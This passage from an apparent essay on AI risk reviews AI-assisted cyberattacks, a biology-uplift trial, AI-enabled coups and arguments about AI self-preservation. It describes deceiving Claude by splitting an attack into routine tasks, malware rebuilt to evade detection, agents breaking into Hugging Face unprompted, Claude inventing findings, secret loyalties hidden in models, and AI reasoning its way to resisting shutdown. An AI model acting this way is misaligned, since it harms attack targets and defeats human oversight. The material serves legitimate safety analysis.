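To measure the effect on votes directly, researchers would have to assign voters at random to AI persuasion during a real campaign and then learn how they voted, which a secret ballot makes difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments on ordinary political advertising, which found small effects whatever the message or audience. A 14-minute conversation is probably more persuasive than an advertisement, but a campaign can show advertisements to people who would never agree to the conversation. Even a small effect can decide a close election. The harm that can be documented now is a large volume of cheaply produced false material, and its effect on elections is unknown.

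### Cyberattacks

Recorded attacks show that criminals and spies use AI to hack real targets, and controlled tests give a better idea of what AI can do on its own.

The best-known case dates from September 2025, when Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours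 finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

That percentage is a share of the work, not a success rate. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions among the 30 or so targets. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything. The account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and outsiders cannot verify most of it. The company had reasons to play the episode down, but also to play it up, because it sells AI for cyber defence.

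By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One operation, which it linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. The attackers had AI agents monitor whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it when one did. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all of the work. In another attack, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

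Anthropic's cases support a narrower claim than its conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. A state espionage service and the affiliates of an established extortion group were already skilled, so these examples mostly show capable people working faster and against more targets. The report also includes a hacktivist and other lone operators who ran campaigns that, in Anthropic's view, would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. But it has no comparison group, and the company says it picked its most notable cases. The 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 are also weak evidence, because the total depends on how hard the company looked as well as on how many people tried. It also excludes anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own computer.

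Tests avoid some of these problems because every model faces the same task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

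A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer Mythos also completed 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. So an unannounced update can matter as much as a launch, and a safety test applies only to the version tested, even if later versions keep the same name.

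AISI also uses a separate set of shorter exercises to estimate the longest task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. Only six of the exercises take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure that model's limit.

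In these tests, the model started with access to the network and an instruction to attack it, no security team responded, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered, and says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. This is a serious restriction, but many real organisations are weakly defended. Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* describes an open letter on AI-enabled attacks that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations signed in August 2026. The letter warned that hospitals and public institutions with outdated software were among those at risk and might have only months to improve. Some signatories sell the AI-powered defences that the letter recommends, but its advice to replace old software is sound even without AI.

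Sceptics have argued that Anthropic oversold Mythos. One of their points, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), is that GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's tests partly support this, since GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones exactly as often as the first version of Mythos did. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it is little reason to worry less, because restricting access to one such model protects less when another company also has one.

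The available evidence does not measure AI's net effect on damage from cyberattacks. The models that help attackers also help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances. If defenders repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them, AI could reduce successful attacks even as attackers use it more. Large companies with security staff will probably benefit first, and a small hospital may face better attackers for some time before it gets better software. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, should not be counted as misuse by people, because nobody had told the agents to attack it.

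### Biological weapons

A chatbot might give someone trying to make a biological weapon the guidance they would otherwise need from an experienced colleague. AI models already outperform experts on some written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. But much of the work takes practical skill, such as keeping a culture sterile or recognizing unhealthy cells, and written tests don't show whether a beginner could do this with a chatbot's help.

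Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal experience worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that is not known to cause disease. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had the internet only. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

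The planned measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so. Taken alone, this is a null result, because a difference of one person could easily be chance.

The null result is also less informative than it should have been, because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculate that, at the lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success if AI had caused one.

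The researchers therefore pooled the five tasks in a statistical model they devised after the fact. It estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibility that AI reduced success, but the estimated chance of at least some benefit is about 85 per cent. Other results also suggest a benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

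The trial suggests that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to turn an ordinary beginner into a competent virologist in eight weeks, or to give a benefit much above 2.6 times on a typical task. High scores on written tests had led many people to expect more. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed by the researchers had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would succeed.

Models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task, and a novice has little chance of spotting such errors. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models could remove some of these obstacles, and better training in using them could remove others, so the result may not last.

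A null result cannot show that there was no uplift, and it applies only to the people and models in the trial. Trained biologists may gain far more, because they can judge an answer and ask a better question. The trial was also easier than real conditions, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a store of materials, and never had to combine the tasks into one project, let alone make a weapon. The trial could therefore understate or overstate the real risk, and its results cannot show which.

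Anthropic says its evaluations of models from 2025, including Claude Opus 4, put them well below the threshold at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For its current models, it says that "the evidence is no longer certain" and that it can no longer give the same assurance. It has therefore released its recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with tighter restrictions on biology questions.

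The two sources roughly agree for 2025, though they concern different kinds of user, since Opus 4 was among the models that Hong and colleagues gave their trial participants. For 2026, a developer cannot rule out that its models seriously help experts, but that is weaker than a finding that they do. The sources therefore don't show that the danger went from nil to real within a year. A company also needs less evidence to restrict a product than a scientist needs to claim an effect, because a mistaken restriction loses some customers, while a mistaken release could do much more harm.

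Anthropic also published five cases in which biological research done with its models worried it. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. One planned experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used weak ones, and Anthropic judged their help limited and mostly clerical. In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The developers of a third-party platform used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse, which Anthropic's own filters could not prevent.

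All of this research could serve medicine as well as weapons, so intent is hard to establish. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not treat its cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. But the cases suggest that the usual picture of biological misuse, a lone amateur with a chatbot, leaves out the people best able to benefit.

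A repeat of the trial with current models would be useful but would need to be much larger. If success rates were as low as in 2025, each group would need more than 400 people, by a rough calculation, for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial would need fewer people if it measured how far they got instead of whether they finished. A trial with trained biologists would address Anthropic's present doubts more directly, but it would be harder to run safely because the participants might succeed.

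## Seizure of power by individuals, companies and states

People who misuse AI usually lack skill or staff, but someone who wants to take over a country more often lacks people willing to follow orders. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to certify a false result and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems did these jobs, he would need to persuade far fewer people.

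Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) base their account in *AI-Enabled Coups* on the argument that even dictators depend on others, which spreads power through society. One of their examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line did dismiss him, but the refusals did Nixon serious political damage. Nixon would not have faced those refusals if software had processed the dismissal.

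A ruler might need only a few automated battalions to carry out a coup, if the rest of the army hesitated. Coups succeeded with 150 soldiers in Gabon in the 1960s, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only ten in Ghana in 1981, because everyone else stood aside. But these countries had all been independent for less than 25 years, so their coups are weak evidence about countries such as the United States or France. Davidson and colleagues accept that even attempted coups are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

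The account, published in April 2025, assumes AI far beyond what existed then. The systems would surpass the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots that could fully replace soldiers and manual workers. There would also be a huge number of them. Davidson and colleagues take a forecast that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second by 2030, and divide it by estimates of what a human brain uses, which vary ten-thousandfold, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. This gives between 1 million and 10 billion artificial workers. The calculation assumes that AI will by then get as much out of each operation as a brain does, and nobody knows whether it will.

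### How an AI-enabled coup would work

An AI system is singularly loyal, in the report's terms, if it serves one person or a small group rather than the institution that uses it. Such loyalty can arise without a plot, as in a scenario where tension with a rival pushes an army to buy robots in a hurry. The head of state, who is commander-in-chief, argues that the robots should obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, and nobody settles which takes priority if the two conflict. Later he gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out.

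The gap is hard to close, because a robot that could stop a coup would sometimes have to refuse an order that its commander insists is legal. Armies may not want to trust a machine with that decision. Today's military AI only follows instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping its use within the law, so an army that replaces the operators also loses this legal check. A leader could also use a good AI adviser to search for a legal loophole that the robots would accept but a human officer would never take seriously.

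This is the most convincing part of the account because it could result from haste and vague drafting alone, without any secrecy. It is also probably the easiest part to prevent, since the people who write the specification can see the conflict in advance. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

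A secretly loyal system would appear to serve the army or ministry that bought it while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that made it. The executive would first tell the company's AI research systems to build the loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would pass it on to the next, until defence contractors used the company's AI to design weapons and the loyalty was built into those too. An army could test the weapons carefully and still miss the problem, because it began in systems that the army never bought.

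Researchers have trained "sleeper agent" models that hide an aim until they can act on it. According to the report, this deception is still basic and easy to discover. Building it in also takes so much technical work that an executive could hardly order it without the staff noticing. The danger therefore depends on AI first taking over the staff's work, and on detection falling behind. Detection could fall behind if one company were far ahead, because outside auditors would then have weaker AI than the company and might not get to see its training data.

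Even if no army used AI, a few people could have sole use of systems that hack, plan and design weapons better than anyone else can. AI companies currently give their employees fairly wide access to models with few safety restrictions, and release a more restricted version to the public some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as models become more dangerous, and they think a chief executive or a head of state could demand an exemption from the new limits. Once AI can develop AI, a company also needs fewer researchers, and researchers are the people most likely to notice and report what an executive is doing.

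### Heads of government and heads of AI companies

A head of government would need the fewest steps to seize power, because he already has legal command of the army and the civil service. He might never need a conventional coup. In Venezuela, Hungary and Poland, leaders worked within the political system to remove checks on their own power, a process political scientists call backsliding. AI could help such a leader find weak points in the constitution, write propaganda and replace reluctant officials. Davidson and colleagues add that he may at first want much less than total power, so a test of his motives at the start would not catch him.

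Tax revenue from AI companies could also make governments less accountable. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to be less accountable than those that rely on taxes from their citizens, a pattern known as the resource curse. If most of a government's revenue came from taxing AI companies, its leader would have less reason to care whether citizens prospered. The comparison seems fair, but it depends heavily on whether citizens still have jobs that the economy needs.

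The head of an AI company has no army and no legal claim to command one, and would have to acquire force without the state noticing. One route is the secret loyalty described above. Another is to hack military systems already in service, which would be easier if the same AI had designed most of them and repeated the same weaknesses. In the most dramatic scenario, a company automates its research and then its factories, and when the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones.

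That last scenario is implausible as a secret project, because factories need land, electricity and deliveries. Davidson and colleagues describe a more plausible version, in which the company builds its factories openly for ordinary business and converts them only when somebody challenges it. They compare this with Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution later supported military conquest. But as they point out, thousands of firms shared that lead. A single company would have to outgrow all its rivals without its own government stepping in to stop it.

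Conspirators of either kind would also have to trust their AI. If it had aims of its own that they had not noticed, it might take power from them after the coup succeeded.

### Control of chips, models and customers

A company can gain power by owning what everybody else needs. For AI, that is mainly computing power, or "compute". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Over that period, companies' share of total performance rose from 40 per cent to 80 per cent, while the share held by governments and universities fell below 20 per cent. About three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China.

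The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, because many owners publish little. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is still representative. Their figures also record where the machines are, but customers in other countries can rent them over the internet.

Epoch AI has since estimated ownership from chip sales. It finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022 to Google alone. Use is less concentrated than ownership:

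| What the figure measures | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance located in the United States | About 75% | March 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI supercomputer performance owned by companies | 80% | 2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| AI compute owned by five companies | 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute used by OpenAI | 10–15% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
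| AI compute used by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google's and Meta's AI laboratories | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the large owners of compute, according to Epoch AI. They have the best-known models but do not control the machines that run them, and the owners could cut them off. Power is therefore more divided than it appears from a list of leading models. Google is the main exception, because it designs most of its own AI chips, owns the largest stock of compute and trains frontier models.

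Rising costs could reduce the number of competitors. The price of the hardware for the leading AI supercomputer has roughly doubled every year, and xAI's Colossus, the largest in March 2025, cost about $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trend holds, the leading system in June 2030 will cost about $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think the money and the chips can probably be found, given commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project, but that electricity may limit growth. The AI industry has huge initial costs and can serve additional customers cheaply, and industries with both features tend towards monopoly.

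If customers depended on one supplier, it could raise prices or set political conditions, and a government that had dismissed the staff who used to do the work could not easily leave. The supplier might also be the only organisation able to check its own systems. Relying on one supplier would also give attackers a single target. In another scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most of an army's officers take advice from the same AI system. Conspirators hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has wide support and is already over. As in Ghana, where ten soldiers could win this way, the officers might believe the message and stay in barracks.

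### How long a lead lasts

The further one developer pulls ahead of its rivals, the greater these dangers become. On the public record, rivals have kept catching up. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, Epoch AI counts 17 successive leading models, which stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks.

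However, the count is of models, so the same company can stay ahead when the leading model changes. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, which kept the company ahead for more than six months. Epoch also treats any rise in the estimated score as a change at the top, even if it is within the margin of error.

Open-weight models matter more for this question, because a developer cannot withdraw them from people who have already downloaded them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap in their scores on a general index was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months, and hacking would be more useful in a coup than most of what the general index measures.

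A lead of a few months is short at the present rate of progress, but it might not be if AI took over AI research. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce as much progress as now takes three years. A rival four months behind would then be as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT. Epoch's figures are no test of this estimate, because they cover a period when people still directed the research.

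Comparing models by release date understates a company's lead, because the company has its best model before the public does. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Someone trying to seize power would use the unreleased model. A rival who downloads an equally good model still needs chips to run it, and someone with a few hundred processors cannot match a company that runs a million copies.

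Some trends also favour competition. Davidson and colleagues report that more than twenty groups have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. Each year the cost of frontier development rises about 2.5-fold, but the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of three, so poorer groups can often copy a leader's results a year or two later. Davidson and colleagues judge these trends weaker than those that favour concentration. Events in the first half of 2026 fit the opposite view rather better, but their argument concerns the period after automation, and a government could end the competition before then by merging its country's developers into one project.

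### What AI adds to the power of a state

Surveillance has always been limited by the number of people available to do it. Cameras and phone taps collect material easily, but someone has to watch or listen to it, decide what matters and connect it with other records. AI can do much of this work while monitoring millions of people at once. A government could then look for dissent across the population instead of having to choose a few suspects.

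The same applies to enforcement. Davidson and colleagues note that most governments have legal powers they lack the staff to use in full. With cheap AI labour, a tax office could audit every donor to an opposition party, and the police could pursue every minor offence at a demonstration. Each case might be lawful, and a court that looked at them one at a time would find little wrong, because the abuse would lie in the choice of targets.

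Some AI tools that could help a government keep power already exist. Russell's impression of China's leading AI start-ups suggests that demand for recognition tools is large. There is much less evidence on whether these tools keep a government in power longer than informers and ordinary police would. Automated forces are further off. An army that uses drones under human control still has operators who can refuse orders, so the argument about coups applies only once the army replaces those operators with automated systems.

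A state could also use AI to dominate other states. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a country with superintelligence might invent weapons as important as nuclear ones, grow its economy much faster than its rivals, or stop them from building powerful AI at all. So a coup in the leading country could put the coup's leaders in charge of much of the world, and AI systems built to preserve their rule might make that rule very hard to end.

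The United States currently has a modest lead. Every frontier model on Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. A seven-month lead would not normally let one nuclear power dictate to another. It would be more dangerous if progress sped up greatly, or if AI could locate the other side's hidden missiles and submarines. Zwetsloot and Dafoe worried about the second possibility.

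### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over Anthropic's refusal to allow two military uses of Claude, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had supported the military through the government's classified networks since June 2024. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

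Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that the Pentagon held that it must be free to put technology it has bought to any lawful use, and that private vendors should not dictate how. Anthropic replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he declared the company a supply chain risk, a label governments had historically kept for foreign adversaries. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also ordered military contractors to end any "commercial activity with Anthropic", as The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic said he had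 no legal authority to do so. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled for the company on four of its five claims on 27 August. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep a hidden way into its models after delivery. Lin found that the company had no such access in national security systems, and that officials had wanted to punish it for criticising them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she also noted officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. A separate, narrower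 case was still pending in a Washington appeals court when Fortune's *Judge* (2026) covered the ruling.

Both sides could claim to be resisting concentrated power. If one company dominated the supply of military AI, its unelected chief executive could decide which lawful operations went ahead. But OpenAI's deal showed that Anthropic did not dominate the supply, so Anthropic's veto was little more than a refusal to sell. The government went beyond buying elsewhere and tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors as well, which would make the next supplier more hesitant to refuse anything.

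The court protected Anthropic, but on narrow grounds. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her main finding concerned retaliation for speech. If officials had quietly moved to a supplier with fewer conditions, that finding would not have applied. The ruling leaves open how far a government may use AI for surveillance or in weapons. It also shows that a supplier's refusal is weak on its own, because the company can lose the work to a competitor, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may be hard to replace that day.

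The government's lawyers argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Lin answered that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. That refutes the case for singling out Anthropic, but it leaves the Pentagon with several suppliers whose products it cannot fully inspect, so a secret loyalty in one of their models could go undetected.

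### Objections

Many people doubt that intelligence brings power so directly. Brilliant strategists lose wars for lack of fuel, and a superb plan for a coup still needs weapons and people to carry them. This objection is a serious problem for the scenario with the company executive, which requires robots that can do most physical work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the cost of running a humanoid robot might one day fall from about $18 an hour to under $1, but they accept that robots able to match people at all tasks need significant technical progress. The objection has less force against a head of government, who already has the weapons and lacks only people willing to use them against their fellow citizens.

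Others rely on institutions to prevent a seizure of power. Courts can overrule a president, legislatures can withhold money, and armies test new equipment for years before they trust it. Lin's ruling is a recent example of a court acting as a check. But institutions also work through people. A judge's order has force because police, clerks and officers will act on it, and because a president who ignored it would lose their help. If he could manage without them, the order would have less force. The objection is therefore sound for now but weakens as automation spreads, which suggests it would be useful to measure how many people a leader would still need to run the army, collect taxes and arrest opponents.

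Regulators could use competition law to block an AI company's mergers, stop it from tying its products together or break up its monopoly, all without relying on a theory about superintelligence. But Davidson and colleagues argue that complex antitrust cases often take many years, that the United States permits a monopoly won without anti-competitive behaviour, and that a chief executive could hide part of the business in subsidiaries or in companies that allies own. If AI progress became very fast, the company might be beyond control before a court ruled.

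A government can act faster than that reply implies. The measures against Anthropic took effect in days, without an antitrust case. But Lin found most of them unlawful, and a president could use equally fast measures against a supplier that refused to help him keep power. Competition law would not stop him, because even if it kept several AI companies in business, he could buy loyal systems from whichever of them agreed to his terms.

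## Why an AI might act to preserve itself

The loyal systems in these coup scenarios serve somebody, but an AI system might also resist being switched off when nobody benefits. This could happen in three ways. A person could make survival the system's main goal. The system could have some other goal that it can reach only by staying on. Or its training could have rewarded behaviour that keeps it running, even if it has no goal that explains this behaviour. Each explanation rests on different assumptions, so evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the others.

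### Survival as an instruction

In Bengio's simplest case, somebody tells a powerful system to put its own survival first. This case doesn't depend on a theory of misalignment, because the system does what its user asked. The motive could be ordinary. An army might want a drone network that keeps working after an enemy destroys its headquarters, and criminals already want software that survives attempts to remove it.

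The hardest assumption to meet is that the system could copy itself to other computers, pay for or steal processing time, and evade the people looking for it. A weak model with the same instruction would be only a nuisance because it could not do these things.

Safer training by the original developer doesn't help much against someone who wants an AI system to preserve itself, since that person can undo the training or start from a model that never had it. In *Written Testimony*, Russell told the Senate in 2023 that none of the research he listed on safe AI design dealt with people who deliberately deploy unsafe systems, and that policing the spread of software seemed essentially impossible. He suggested using hardware instead, since very few companies make advanced chips. Governments might require computers to check each program and refuse to run any that lacked proof of its safety. He admitted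 that this would be a huge undertaking, and it presumably wouldn't cover chips already in use. Russell also wanted providers to build in a proven way to terminate a system and all its copies, but someone who wants the system to survive would leave that out.

### Survival as a means to something else

Most of the debate is about systems that nobody has told to survive. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be an instrumental goal for most of them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) gives the reason in a quote from Russell, one of its co-authors: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

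Suppose finishing a task is worth 100 to a system. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off first, and preventing this would reduce the value by 5, perhaps by taking time from the task. If the system allows shutdown, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80. If it prevents shutdown, its expected value is 100 − 5 = 95. A system that maximises expected value will therefore resist. Its developer could add a penalty for resisting, but the system would still resist if the penalty were below 15. If the developer would catch the system only half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 30.

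This calculation doesn't involve fear or a wish to live, but its result depends on the numbers. If the chance of shutdown were only 4 per cent, resisting would gain 4 and cost 5, so the system would leave its off switch alone. If the task were worth 1,000, a penalty would have to exceed 195 to deter resistance.

A developer could compensate the system for being switched off instead of punishing it for resisting. In this example, the compensation must be between 75 and 100. With less, the system still resists, and with more, it does better by getting itself switched off. The developer would also have to know how much the system values the task, which is hard to find out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in work by Nate Soares and others, who could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

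Bostrom broadened the argument in 2012 into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that some things help with a very wide range of goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Besides self-preservation, he listed keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

The argument applies only if a system pursues a goal consistently over time and hasn't finished it when somebody wants to switch the system off. The system must also recognise that shutdown is possible and have some way of preventing it. Finally, its goal must give little or no weight to people's wish to stop it.

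Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, thinks a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless somebody builds in a drive to survive. Omohundro's example is a partial counterargument, since the system in it has no such drive and resists anyway. But designers do choose the task, how far ahead the system plans and what it can control, and a system that answers one question and then stops has little reason to protect itself. LeCun is on weaker ground in assuming that developers can reliably give a system the goals they choose. Russell told the Senate that large language models may be forming objectives that nobody can discover. If he is right, developers can't be sure that a system has no drive to survive.

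### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot designed with a reason to defer to people. Its goal is to produce whatever a particular person values, but it is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, the robot can take it immediately, which bypasses human oversight; switch itself off; or propose the action to the person, who either allows it or switches the robot off.

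Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off gives 0. If the robot defers and she knows whether the action is good, she allows it if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring is best because her decision reflects information the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

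The advantage of deferring disappears if the robot is certain. When it is sure the action is worth +10, acting at once and deferring to a person who never errs both yield 10. If she wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring yields 9 on average, and the robot does better by bypassing her.

The table extends the example to a person who makes the wrong choice at a fixed rate. This is a simplification, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

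| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless person | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without permission |

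An uncertain robot with an unreliable overseer shuts down, which is safe but not very useful. A confident robot tolerates very few human mistakes. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child turn it off. But a wrongly confident robot behaves just like a rightly confident one, and people need the off switch for when the robot's confidence is wrong.

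Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions available to it. A company therefore has a commercial reason to sell a more confident robot. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her decision about the switch. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

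The game's largest assumption is that the robot already has the person's interests as its goal. A system with some other goal would have no such reason to defer to the person. The game therefore describes a design to aim for. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that the technology behind such designs was far from ready for regulators to require it.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers, including LeCun, have suggested that people who worry about power-seeking AI are projecting human traits onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle this mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward. They asked which actions are optimal for most possible reward functions, rather than assuming a particular goal. They defined power as the ability to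 achieve a wide range of goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses models with a finite number of states, where shutdown is a state the system can't leave. It proves that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown, at least for a system that maximises its average reward over the long run. This is because staying on keeps more outcomes within reach.

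Here, "most" means most of the ways to assign a given set of values to the possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry or he eats an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. If ten outcomes required staying alive, death would be best in only one in every eleven assignments.

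This proof about optimal policies doesn't settle how trained models behave, because they are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledged this but expected their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli then showed, without assuming optimality, that a similar tendency appears whenever a decision procedure is "retargetable", which roughly means that for any setting that makes it choose death, rearranging the setting makes it choose survival. Even a Pac-Man that picks his ending at random qualifies, since he stays alive in two of the three endings, so the tendency in these theorems needn't involve anything like a motive.

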